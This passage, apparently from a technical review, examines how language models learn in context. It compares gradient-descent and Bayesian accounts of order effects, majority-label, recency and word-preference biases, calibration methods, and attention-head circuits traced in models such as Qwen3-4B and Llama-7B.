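where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This is online gradient descent on squared error with a learning rate of 1 − γ, and the discount factor of 0.88 fitted to Llama-3.1-8B corresponds to a learning rate of 0.12. After the first few flips, no test of the predictions could separate the two, because they are the same calculation.

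There is also a theoretical reason to expect a causal mask to produce something like online descent. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, added the mask to von Oswald's construction. With one layer, the mask doesn't change the prediction, because the new input comes last and can attend to every demonstration. With more layers it does, because each demonstration's error then depends only on that demonstration and the ones before it. In the example above, two layers without the mask give w = 1.38 in either order. With the mask, they give 1.47 if the demonstration with x = 2 comes last and 1.50 if it comes first.

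As the number of layers grows, the masked network approaches online descent with a step just large enough to fit the latest demonstration exactly. With one input variable, the earlier demonstration then has no influence. The estimate of w ends at 1.5 or 2 depending on which demonstration comes last, while the least-squares answer is 1.6. With several input variables, earlier demonstrations still matter in directions that later ones don't involve. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes another construction that leads to similar conclusions.

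These results concern weights chosen by hand. Ding and colleagues also trained ordinary 24-layer transformers on linear regression. The mean squared error was 0.016 with the causal mask and 0.0025 when the demonstrations could all attend to each other. Many algorithms besides online descent could produce the higher error. A causal mask also doesn't have to cause large order effects. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a causally masked model, trained on logistic regression, whose predictions hardly changed across ten orders and stayed close to the ideal ones.

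Alternatively, the network may perform something like full-batch gradient descent while positional information disturbs the result, as in the corresponding Bayesian account. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023) gave small transformers identical positional encodings, and they still learned regression tasks from examples about as well as least squares and ridge regression. So transformers can learn these tasks in context without positional information. This doesn't show that they use gradient descent, because least squares and ridge regression can also be solved directly, without iteration.

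### Information flow between layers

Deutch and colleagues raise a different objection, which also applies to online descent. Finetuning computes the error at the model's output and passes it back through the network, so the update to an early layer depends on all the later ones. When a model processes a prompt, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, a restriction they call *layer causality*. An early layer therefore has no access to the error that its finetuning update would depend on. The objection affects Dai's claim but not von Oswald's construction, where one layer can compute the gradient because it belongs to a simple linear model.

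To see whether another form of gradient descent would resemble in-context learning more closely, Deutch and colleagues designed one in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from its own error. This raised the average similarity to in-context learning from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs, and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. The similarities were still low, and they could not rule out other causes of the improvement, such as larger updates.

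Deutch and colleagues first had to correct Dai's measures. Dai's group had rescaled the attention outputs before comparing them, and Deutch's group showed that after this rescaling, two unrelated random changes could have a similarity of 0.25 if they were large enough. That is higher than either average that Dai's group reported.

They also ran the comparison on untrained models, which cannot learn in context. Over five tasks, the corrected similarity of attention outputs averages 0.088 for untrained models and 0.086 for trained ones. The similarity of attention scores was higher for trained models, at 0.22 against 0.15. If untrained models resemble finetuning about as closely as trained ones do, the resemblance is hardly evidence about how trained models learn in context.

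### How large the effects are now

In early reports, changing only the order of the examples changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in 15 later models, most of them small open-weight ones. They used ten sets of examples for each task, put each set in ten orders, and tested every combination on 500 questions. Order affected accuracy almost as much as the choice of examples did. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 0.0197 across orders of the same examples and 0.0225 across different sets, or about two percentage points in each case.

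For GPT-5 nano, the order of examples mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (0.0234 against 0.0198). On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the choice mattered more (0.0220 against 0.0139). These figures can understate how much individual predictions change, because a question that a model newly gets right cancels one it newly gets wrong.

The effect also depends on the number and type of demonstrations. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that in classification tasks, sensitivity to order falls as demonstrations are added, but that it does not fall when the demonstrations contain worked reasoning. Online descent with a fixed step size gives the latest examples as much influence after 100 demonstrations as after ten, unless the examples agree so well that there is little error left to correct. The classification result is therefore some evidence against this version of gradient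 descent. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (November 2026) described order effects as still widespread, both in text-only models and in models that also process images.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) found that, in text classification and linear regression, the standard deviation of the loss across demonstration orders was about 11% of the average loss. It treated order as unimportant, which is reasonable when estimating how much each demonstration helps. But if the network were performing full-batch gradient descent, order would change the loss only through rounding error, and 11% is far too large for that.

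### Refuting a mechanism is easier than identifying one

If language models had ignored order, that would not have shown that they perform gradient descent, because least squares, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a Bayesian counting heads and tails also ignore order. Testing for a strict invariance is therefore useful mainly when the invariance fails, since a failure rules out every mechanism that has it.

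Other similarities to gradient descent have the same weakness. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaves much like gradient descent, but also much like a nearest-neighbour classifier given the same demonstrations. It also describes an earlier finding that rare examples influence language models more than common ones, as one would expect if the models learn from their errors. But rare examples also influence a Bayesian learner more. If it starts with a uniform prior and sees four heads and one tail, another head raises its predicted probability of heads by 0.04, whereas another tail lowers it by 0.09.

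The gradient-descent account can also become too flexible to refute. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a prompt affects a transformer block in the same way as a change in the block's weights. As the prompt gets longer, the successive changes take the form of online gradient descent. But they acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way if one chooses a suitable loss for each step afterwards. An account that allows this can fit any order effect, just as a Bayesian account with a freely adjustable prior can fit any prediction.

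A testable version of the gradient descent account has to specify the loss, the starting point and the step size in advance. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) comes close to this for sequences of discrete tokens. It constructs a three-layer transformer that performs one step of mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent suited to probabilities, and proves that this step approximates the optimal Bayesian prediction. It also reports that small trained transformers matched the construction in their predictions and attention patterns. In these networks, at least, mirror descent can be the algorithm that approximately solves the problem the Bayesian account describes.

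## Biases toward frequent and familiar labels

Gradient descent and Bayesian inference are both accounts of how a model learns the relation between inputs and labels. But a model's answers can also depend on how often a label appears in the prompt and how familiar it is as a word, apart from its relation to the inputs.

### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found three biases of this kind in GPT-3. Their main example was labeling the sentiment of sentences from film reviews as Positive or Negative. The accuracy of the version with 2.7 billion weights ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the four demonstrations it was given.

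*Majority-label bias* is a preference for the label that occurs most often among the demonstrations in the prompt. In a test of factual recall with four demonstrations, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, but only 24.7% of the correct answers matched one of them. With a single demonstration, GPT-3 often repeated its label, so on some tasks it did worse with one demonstration than with none.

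The second was a recency effect, which could outweigh the first. After three Positive demonstrations followed by one Negative, GPT-3 answered Negative nearly 90% of the time. (The paper's text gives this prompt as "P P N" but also describes three quarters of the examples as Positive, so a P must be missing.) In the factual task, GPT-3 overpredicted the answers from the third and fourth demonstrations by 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points, and those from the first two by about 8.4 points each.

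The third, *common-token bias*, is a preference for words that are frequent in the training text. In a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 labels, a label's frequency on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often GPT-3 chose it.

### Measuring the bias with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues found that together these biases usually caused a simple shift in the model's probabilities. For one prompt, GPT-3 would have been 94% accurate if it had answered Positive only when the probability of Positive exceeded 0.68 instead of 0.50.

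To estimate the shift without labelled data, they replaced the query with a *content-free input* such as "N/A". After one Negative demonstration ("Subpar acting") and one Positive ("Beautiful film"), GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability for a real query by its probability for the content-free input, and chooses the label with the larger result. With two labels, this amounts to

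corrected log-odds = log-odds for the query − log-odds for "N/A"

Here the second term is log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48 nats. With four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at classifying news articles from 61.0% to 85.9%, but raised its accuracy at classifying sentiment only from 93.6% to 94.3%.

The content-free input measures the size of the shift but doesn't identify its cause. In the "N/A" example, the labels are balanced, so the cause can't be majority-label bias, but it could be a preference for the word "Positive" or for the latest label. Swapping the two demonstrations would help to separate these, because a recency effect would reverse while a preference for the word would stay the same. With another pair of demonstrations, GPT-3's accuracy was 88.5% when the Positive one came last and 51.3% when the Negative one did, so order was at least part of the cause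 there.

### Newer and larger models

Majority-label bias has been weaker in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) measured the association between the majority label among four demonstrations and the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The association was 0.33 for the base model with 2 billion weights and 0.12 for the base model with 7 billion. After instruction tuning, the figures were 0.04 and 0.01.

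Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, gave Llama-2 and Mistral models eight demonstrations for each of 197 two-label tasks. The models' bias hardly increased with label imbalance until at least seven of the eight demonstrations had the same label. In *BiasICL* (2025), by contrast, models that interpret medical images gave a share of positive diagnoses that rose almost linearly with the share of positive demonstrations.

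A model can favor one label even when its demonstrations are balanced. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models with 8 to 9 billion weights on 20 pairs of label words. Two were ordinary language models, and three were diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds. With eight demonstrations in alternating order, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same label to at least 80% of the queries for 13 of the 18 pairs they could score. Qwen3.5-9B did so for 7 of 20 pairs. Accuracy can hide this bias, because a model that always gives the same answer still scores 50% on a balanced test.

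*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in multiple-choice tests, models with fewer than 32 billion weights generally had stronger preferences for particular answer options. Greater size and longer reasoning both reduced these preferences, but balancing the option labels among the demonstrations could strengthen them in models with fewer than a trillion weights. Most of the detailed evidence on mechanisms comes from much smaller models that answer without reasoning first.

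### Four candidate mechanisms

Suppose k of n demonstrations are labeled Positive, and the model would answer Positive with probability q from the query's text alone. At least four mechanisms could bias its answer.

The simplest is a fixed preference, which adds a constant to the log-odds of one word whatever the prompt contains.

Another mechanism is copying by count, in which the model copies a label chosen at random from the demonstrations with probability c and otherwise answers from the text. The probability of Positive is then (1 − c)q + c × k/n, where q is the probability of answering Positive from the text alone and k of the n demonstrations are labeled Positive.

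A third possibility is that the model infers the base rate, the proportion of Positive cases in the source of the examples. Starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, the base-rate odds are

(k + 1) / (n − k + 1)

Three Positive demonstrations and one Negative give odds of 4/2, or 2:1, which adds log 2 = 0.69 nats to the log-odds of Positive for every query. This shift is correct if the demonstrations and the query are random draws from the same source, just as the proportion of engineers is relevant when someone picks a sketch at random from the group. A query whose text favours Negative by 3 to 1 should still be labelled Negative, but at odds of only 3 to 2. One whose text favours Negative by 1.5 to 1 should switch to Positive.

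Some majority-label bias is therefore good inference, and contextual calibration removes it along with the rest. Removing the justified part does no harm on a test where half the sentences are positive, but nothing in the prompt indicates that the test is balanced. The size of the justified shift also depends on the prior. Someone who expects roughly balanced labels, and so starts from Beta(10,10), would shift by only 0.17 nats.

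Finally, an attention head might collect labels from the demonstrations and give some positions more weight than others. It would shift the log-odds of Positive in proportion to its total attention on Positive labels minus that on Negative ones. For example, if four labels receive 10%, 10%, 20% and 60% of the attention, in that order, three Positives followed by a Negative would shift the log-odds towards Negative. The weights could also depend on how similar each demonstration is to the query.

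The table gives the bias that each mechanism would produce on its own. The columns for random and flipped labels assume that the number of each label stays the same.

| Mechanism | More Positive demonstrations | Random labels | Flipped labels | Meaningless labels | Empty query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference | No change | No change | No change | A different constant for each word | The same constant, even with no demonstrations |
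| Copying by count | Probability rises in a straight line | No change | No change | Same as for real words | Moves towards k/n |
| Base-rate inference | Log-odds rise, with less effect on clear queries | No change | No change | Same as for real words | (k + 1)/(n + 2) |
| Uneven attention | Depends on where they are | Worse answers, if attention follows similarity | Reversed answers, if attention follows similarity | Same as for real words | Depends on order |

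A query whose text clearly favors one label distinguishes copying from base-rate inference better than an empty query does. With eight Positive demonstrations and an empty query, a model that only copies gives Positive a probability of 1, and the base-rate formula gives 0.9. Suppose instead that the query's text alone gives Positive a probability of 0.01, three of four demonstrations are Positive, and the model copies 30% of the time. Copying raises the probability to 0.23, whereas base-rate inference raises it to only 0.02.

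Adding demonstrations in the same 3:1 ratio also helps distinguish the base-rate shift from copying. The base-rate shift grows from 0.69 nats with four demonstrations to 1.02 with 32, because the label proportion becomes more certain, while the effect of copying stays the same.

### What imbalance rules out

Copying by count and inferring a constant base rate both predict a shift towards Positive after three Positives followed by a Negative, so neither fully explains GPT-3's shift towards Negative. Uneven attention to the examples could explain it, and so could inferring a base rate that changes over time. With a discount factor of 0.3, the leaky counter from the coin-flip experiments favours Negative by 2.4 to 1 after this sequence.

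Reif and Schwartz's results are harder to explain by copying. One of their measures of bias was how far the model's average probabilities were from equal, which under copying should grow steadily with imbalance. It barely changed until the imbalance was extreme. Base-rate inference fits better. With five, six, seven and eight of eight demonstrations sharing a label, it predicts shifts of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20 nats, so the largest increases come at the end, and the smaller shifts would have little effect on clear queries. (When all eight have the same label, the model might also take it to be the only possible answer.)

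The nearly linear increase in *BiasICL* fits copying, but it also fits base-rate inference if the images are hard to interpret, because (k + 1)/(n + 2) rises linearly with k. Separating easy images from hard ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

When the evidence is weak, even an extreme preference for the more common label can be close to optimal. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o classified students' learning styles from their conversations. With examples in the prompt, it correctly labelled 112 of 114 "sensing" students but none of the 39 "intuitive" ones. Its accuracy was 73%, while always answering "sensing" would have given 75%. The proportions of students in each group can't explain all of GPT-4o's preferences, though. For a trait that split the students 80 to 73, adding the examples reversed its preference.

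### A preference for particular words

Guo and Yuan provide the best evidence for something like a fixed preference. In one set of comparisons, they kept the film-review sentences and changed only the label words. All five models worked well with "strong" and "weak". With "circle" and "square", "circle" made up more than 80% of the answers in 170 of 172 conditions with at least four demonstrations. Before seeing any demonstrations, the models already gave "circle" an average probability between 0.70 and 0.83.

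In 33 of the 45 cases where a model mostly gave one label, it also preferred that label without demonstrations. The frequency of the words in ordinary text predicted the preferred label much less well. Where one label was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the models favoured the more common one in 7 of 14 cases, which is no better than chance. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) also found no consistent preference for particular option letters among models of different sizes trained on the same data. "Common-token bias" may therefore be a poor name for many preferences between words.

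These preferences can change with the prompt. The diffusion model iLLaDA leaned towards "safe" over "unsafe" without demonstrations, but always answered "unsafe" when given four or more. With "ancient" and "modern", some models favoured "ancient" when the two labels alternated and "modern" when all the examples of one label came first. Adding a space after "Answer:" also reversed some biases.

Some results contradict both majority-label bias and recency bias. When the demonstrations alternate between "true" and "false", starting with "true", an odd number of them includes one more "true" than "false" and ends with "true". Llama-3 answered "true" to 28–44% of queries after odd numbers of demonstrations, but to 79–91% after even numbers from ten upwards. A circuit that suppresses the latest label could produce this pattern, whereas copying, base-rate inference and extra attention to recent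 labels would all produce the opposite.

Guo and Yuan also used calibration to investigate the cause. Subtracting the log-odds for a content-free input restored balance in 16 of the 45 cases they examined. Subtracting the model's average log-odds over the test questions restored balance in all 45, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because centring the scores would tend to balance the answers whatever the mechanism. Accuracy also recovered in 36 of the 45, which is more informative. In those cases the model had still distinguished the queries, but a shared shift in its log-odds had hidden the distinction.

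A content-free input can miss part of the shift because the bias may depend on the kind of text in the query. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaced "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. Reif and Schwartz found that the original method often increased bias in instruction-tuned models, possibly because such models rarely see placeholder inputs in training. They got better results by removing each demonstration from the prompt in turn and using its text as the query.

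### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

Changing the labels in the demonstrations shows whether a model uses which label goes with which text or only the labels themselves. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels with random ones and found that performance barely fell in 12 models, including GPT-3. The demonstrations still helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. When the model wasn't otherwise given the possible labels, even random English words worked better than no labels.

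A model that already knows how to judge sentiment and takes only the list of labels from the prompt would behave this way. The result is also compatible with a fixed preference for certain labels, copying labels by count, and base-rate inference, since none of these depends on how inputs are paired with labels. It is harder to reconcile with a model that relies mainly on the labels of similar demonstrations.

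However, one variant tested by Min and colleagues suggests that similarity matters. They replaced the text of every demonstration with the query and gave each copy a random label. Performance was significantly worse than with most other kinds of demonstration. Mechanisms that depend only on counts don't predict this difference, but attention based on similarity does, because every demonstration matches the query perfectly while its label is random. The repetition might also have disrupted the model for other reasons.

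Flipping the labels is a stronger test than making them random, because flipped labels consistently follow the opposite rule. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that small models mostly kept using the labels in their ordinary sense, whereas large models could follow the reversal. The ability to learn from unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar" also appeared mainly in large models. Instruction tuning strengthened the learning of new pairings, but it strengthened the use of ordinary meanings more.

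Later studies found that the pairing of inputs with labels matters more than the experiment with random labels suggested. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with correct ones. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, found that the prompt template and the model's size affect how well the model tolerates wrong labels. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, found that larger models were more easily distracted by noise than smaller ones. A model that attends more to demonstrations can learn a reversed rule, but accidental errors can also mislead it.

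Similarity-based attention and Bayesian inference about the rule that connects texts to labels can each explain how a large model follows flipped labels, but the three mechanisms that ignore pairing cannot. *Beyond the Black Box* takes the Bayesian view and treats learning as updating counts. Suppose training counts as 20 examples of the ordinary rule and one of the reversed rule. After 16 flipped demonstrations, the odds still favour the ordinary rule by 20 to 17, but after 32 they favour the reversed rule by 33 to 20.

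The Bayesian account doesn't by itself predict the effect of model size. As Wei and colleagues note, larger models may have stronger priors about what labels mean, which should make them slower to change. The account must also assume that larger models give each demonstration more weight or assign a higher prior probability to a reversed rule.

### Attention at the label positions

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context*, looked for the parts of Llama-7B and GPT-J that handle labels. They used "foo" and "bar" as labels so that the models had to learn the pairing from four demonstrations. In each model, they found 12 important attention heads, six supporting "foo" and six supporting "bar".

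In Llama-7B, removing the six foo heads cut accuracy from 86.0% to almost zero when "foo" was correct and raised it from 89.0% to 99.2% when "bar" was correct. Removing the bar heads cut accuracy from 89.0% to 35.4% when "bar" was correct and raised it from 86.0% to 99.3% when "foo" was correct. Each group of heads therefore pushes the model toward its own label, whether or not that label is correct.

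Yu and Ananiadou propose that these heads compare the query with each demonstration and collect labels in proportion to the match. When they removed one of two foo demonstrations, total attention to foo labels fell in the foo heads, and attention to bar labels rose in the bar heads. They explain majority-label bias by this shift in attention. But attention weights always add up to 1, so removing a foo label would tend to cause a similar shift in almost any head that attends to labels.

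They then strengthened the contribution from the positions of the rarer label. The changes in accuracy caused by imbalance shrank by 29.1% in Llama-7B and 14.9% in GPT-J, although they grew on one of GPT-J's five datasets. This is weak evidence about the cause of majority-label bias, since strengthening the rarer label's contribution would reduce the bias whatever its cause.

Yu and Ananiadou's test of recency is more informative because it removes a suspected cause instead of offsetting the bias. When they removed the effect of position from the attention scores in the 12 heads, the standard deviation of accuracy across four orders fell by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J. Position information in these heads is therefore part of the cause, but most of the order effect remained, and they suggest that it arises in earlier layers.

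Attention and base-rate inference may be compatible explanations. A head that attends equally to every label position computes the proportion of each label, which is most of what a Bayesian needs to estimate the base rate. In Marr's terms, attention would implement a computation whose purpose is to estimate the base rate. Researchers could test this by making the total attention to each label match its justified base-rate odds and checking whether the remaining bias disappears.

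Attention to a label doesn't always increase its probability. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) examined the five attention heads that did worst on a sentiment task with four demonstrations. Three of them attended strongly to the labels, usually more to the correct one, but lowered that label's probability.

The same paper found components that favoured one label for every question in the test set, which is what a fixed preference might look like inside a network. *UniBias* (2024) searches for such components by converting the output of each attention head, and of vectors in the feed-forward layers (the small networks that process each position separately), into scores for the label words. A grid search sets the thresholds for calling a component biased, so the number of biased components found depends partly on that tuning. A network with a biased component may still give unbiased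 answers, because other components can cancel its effect.

Where the bias appears in the network can differ between models. Guo and Yuan converted the activity at each layer of three models into label scores. In Llama-3, the difference between the labels' scores stayed near zero through the middle layers and appeared only in the last few. In one of the diffusion models, the difference was already large for some pairs at the input, before any attention layer had processed the prompt.

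### Errors that come from scoring the answers

Some label biases depend on how researchers turn a model's probabilities into an answer. When a label contains several tokens, its score is usually the product of their probabilities, so each extra token lowers the score. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) found that, with this scoring, Llama 3.1 8B chose short topic labels such as "Health" and "Sports" too often.

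Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this penalty but creates another bias. Suppose "Health" is one token with probability 0.10, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.99. The products are 0.10 and 0.045, so "Health" scores higher. With the same network probabilities, the geometric means are 0.10 and 0.35, so "Business & Finance" scores higher, mainly because its last two tokens are easy to predict after the first.

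The product of a label's token probabilities correctly gives the model's probability of producing that exact text. But a topic can have many names, and a model that identifies an article's topic as business may give some of its probability to "Economics" or "Money". The error comes from treating the probability of one name as the probability of the topic.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take the geometric mean and then divide it by the same quantity for content-free inputs. Over eight datasets with five demonstrations, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally, from 54.2 to 63.5. Calibrating whole labels without first adjusting for length lowered the average to 15.4, because dividing by the tiny baseline probabilities of long labels made the model predict them almost regardless of the text.

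A preference that follows the number of tokens and changes with the scoring rule is therefore better evidence about the scoring than about how the network learns from demonstrations. Researchers can check for such a preference by using labels of equal length. Guo and Yuan did this with three new pairs of words, and their models still often gave one label to nearly every query. Adjusting for length also corrected none of the 15 biased cases where they tried it, so those preferences must have another cause.

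## A traced circuit in which two order effects cancel

In Llama-7B and GPT-J, Yu and Ananiadou traced part of the recency effect to position information in 12 attention heads, but most of the effect remained after their correction. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three newer models do a similar task, from the demonstrations to the answer. They found heads that favour recent labels and others that push against the latest label. In Qwen3-4B, the two effects roughly cancel when the prompt has 12 demonstrations, so the answers show almost no overall preference for late labels.

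The other two models are SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and none of the three has had instruction tuning. Each prompt lists sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, and ends with a new sentence and an arrow. For example, a complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter is labeled "bar", and a line about a gorgeous evening with old friends is labeled "foo". If the new sentence is "I would not go back to that place", the right answer is "bar". The words "foo" and "bar" have no connection to the sentences' meaning outside the prompt, so the model can only get the pairing from the prompt.

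Gao and Gao score each answer by its *margin*, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At a margin of 2 nats, the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

### Matched prompts and the memory at the labels

Most of the experiments use pairs of prompts that differ in only one place, such as a sentence or a label. Gao and Gao run the model on both prompts, then copy some of the internal activity from one run into the same position in the other, a method called *activation patching*. If copying one head's output reproduces most of the difference between the two answers, that head carries most of the information responsible for that difference. Gao and Gao also ablate heads by replacing their output with its average over many prompts, and compare the effect with that of ablating random heads from the same layers.

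The *key* at each position determines how much attention a head gives it, and the *value* is what the head copies from it. Patching keys and values separately shows what a label token contributes to attention and to copying. The table gives the effects on Qwen3-4B's margin, in nats, of patching keys and values in the eight heads that distinguish the classes most sharply.

| Difference between the two prompts | Full effect | Keys of eight heads | Values of eight heads |
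|---|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar" exchanged throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One demonstration's sentence replaced by one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The value therefore holds the label, and the key holds the class of the sentence before the label. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so little else about the sentence affects the answer.

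Copying the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the full effect of exchanging the labels. As Gao and Gao point out, this is not evidence for the circuit, because it would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at those tokens, and the difference can reach the rest of the network only through their keys and values.

About twenty heads in the middle layers write the sentence's class into the label token. Some failures arise at this step. For example, the models never learned rules about a word's third letter, no matter how many demonstrations they saw. When Gao and Gao wrote a class signal into such prompts by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. They couldn't have told from chance-level accuracy alone whether a model failed to represent the class or failed to use it.

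### Readers, a gate and brakes

At the final arrow, about 90 *reader heads* in the upper layers compare the new sentence's class with the keys at the label tokens and copy the labels whose keys match. In the restaurant example, they attend more to labels that follow complaints, so they mostly copy "bar". *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference* (2024) had already outlined a similar search-and-copy step, along with other routes that bypass it.

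Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning is retrieval in this setting, and that no step resembles gradient descent. The two are more alike than this suggests, because in von Oswald's construction the first step of gradient descent from zero also adds up the labels, weighted by how well each input matches the new one. They first differ at the second step of gradient descent, which requires the error on each demonstration.

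Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to read still has to attend somewhere. The reader heads then attend to the first token of the prompt, which acts as an *attention sink*. When some label in the prompt has occurred more than once, a pattern of activity called a *gate* appears at the final arrow. The gate lowers the sink's attention score, which shifts the readers' attention to the labels.

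Finally, 24 *brake heads* in Qwen3-4B push against the label that appeared most recently. The table shows how removing each group of heads changes the margin when there are twelve demonstrations.

| Heads removed | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |

Gao and Gao removed each of 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B individually, and no removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. A search for a single responsible head would therefore have missed the brakes, even though removing 24 of them together had a large effect.

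The brakes resemble heads that *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes in GPT-2 small, which suppress a token that other heads are copying. Cutting off the signal from the copying heads stopped the suppressing heads from attending more to the correct name than to the wrong one. If Qwen's brakes react the same way, removing the readers also weakens the brakes, so the loss of 0.74 nats understates how much the readers contribute.

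### A bias hidden by its opposite

Shuffling the twelve demonstrations leaves Qwen3-4B's average margin unchanged but shifts the margin by more than a nat on half the prompts. The model's output therefore depends on order, though one might still infer from the unchanged average that the model doesn't consistently prefer late labels.

That average is weak evidence, because a strongly biased model would pass the same test. Suppose a model added 1 nat to the log-odds of whichever label came last. With six demonstrations per label in random order, the last label is correct half the time, so the bonus would raise the margin by 1 nat in half of the orders and lower it by 1 nat in the rest. A bonus of any size would leave the average margin unchanged.

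A better test is to compare the margin across prompts by the position of the last demonstration of the matching class. Gao and Gao also did this, and found the intact model close to neutral at twelve demonstrations. But the reader heads attend more to later labels. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, which multiplies the attention by 1.6 to 2.3. When Gao and Gao removed the brakes, the model preferred whichever label came last. So components can be biased even when the model's answers show no bias on average.

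A preference for the last label appears when the brakes are removed, which is evidence that they cancel a recency effect. The 1.39-nat rise in the margin is not itself evidence about order. If the brakes pushed only against the last label, they would lower the margin on half of the prompts and raise it on the other half, so removing them would hardly change the average. They must also oppose the correct answer more generally, as heads that suppress copying would.

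The cancellation also holds only on average. The readers' pull depends on where the matching sentences are, while the brakes respond to the latest label, so the two effects may not be equal on a given prompt. Earlier stages can also add order effects. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports that in Gemma-2 2B, the representation of each demonstration depends on the ones before it, to an extent that varies between tasks.

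Changing the number of demonstrations could have revealed the opposed effects without looking inside the network. At six demonstrations, the brakes outweigh the readers and Qwen3-4B leans away from the latest label. An experimenter who used only twelve would have reported no such bias. In SmolLM3-3B, the order effect changes sign between six and twelve demonstrations. A leaky counter favours recent evidence at every length, so it can't be the whole mechanism. Similar brakes might also explain why Llama-3 answered "true" less often in Guo and Yuan's experiments when the demonstrations ended with "true".

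When two effects oppose each other, correcting only one can leave the other with nothing to offset it. In Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou's correction reduced the variation in attention across orders by 40.1%, but reduced the variation in accuracy by much less. They suggest earlier layers as a cause. Another could be heads that had been offsetting the recency effect, though their experiments don't test this.

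Ablation can also remove a position effect instead of exposing one. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models up to eight demonstrations of a rule, such as addition, but had one follow a different rule, such as multiplication. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average, and the size of the drop depended on the odd demonstration's position. On the arithmetic task, 81% of the new errors in Qwen3-4B followed the odd demonstration's rule.

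Jiao and colleagues then looked for heads that attend unevenly to the demonstrations and whose output changes most when the favoured position is the corrupted one. Removing eight of these heads moderately reduced the differences between positions, so they contribute to the position effect, unlike Qwen's brakes, which conceal one. Removing them also raised accuracy on the corrupted prompts by a relative 11.1% in Llama-3.2-3B but by only 0.9% in Qwen3-4B. Removing random heads lowered it by about 2% in both models.

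### Word meanings against demonstrations

A cancellation also occurs when the labels are meaningful words. Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals and food with the words "animal" and "food", then swapped the labels. Across this and three similar tasks, Qwen3-0.6B had an average margin of 2.18 nats with the natural labels and −0.03 with the swapped ones, which looks like guessing.

The two conditions together show that it isn't. If the demonstrations contribute R to the margin and the words' ordinary meanings contribute P, the margin is R + P with natural labels and R − P with exchanged ones. Half the sum of the two margins gives R = 1.07, and half the difference gives P = 1.10. The demonstrations had a substantial effect, but the meanings cancelled it when the labels were exchanged. For Qwen3-8B, the margins of 6.74 and 1.05 give R = 3.90 and P = 2.85, so the demonstrations have the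 larger effect. This calculation needs only the model's answers, but it assumes that the two contributions add and have the same size in both conditions.

The brakes' total effect against word meaning grew from 1.7 nats in the 0.6B model to 4.0 in the 8B model, and the margin on exchanged labels rose with it. This could help explain why larger models follow such labels better. The 0.6B model has the same kinds of component in a different balance. The evidence is a correlation across four sizes of one model family.

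### Recency and prior knowledge

Recency effects may also depend on what a model already knows. Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, tested eight kinds of task, from arbitrary pairs of letters and numbers to countries and their capitals, using 24 orderings of the demonstrations for each. Recency effects were 43% stronger on tasks where the model had little prior knowledge, and the correlation between prior knowledge and recency was −0.494.

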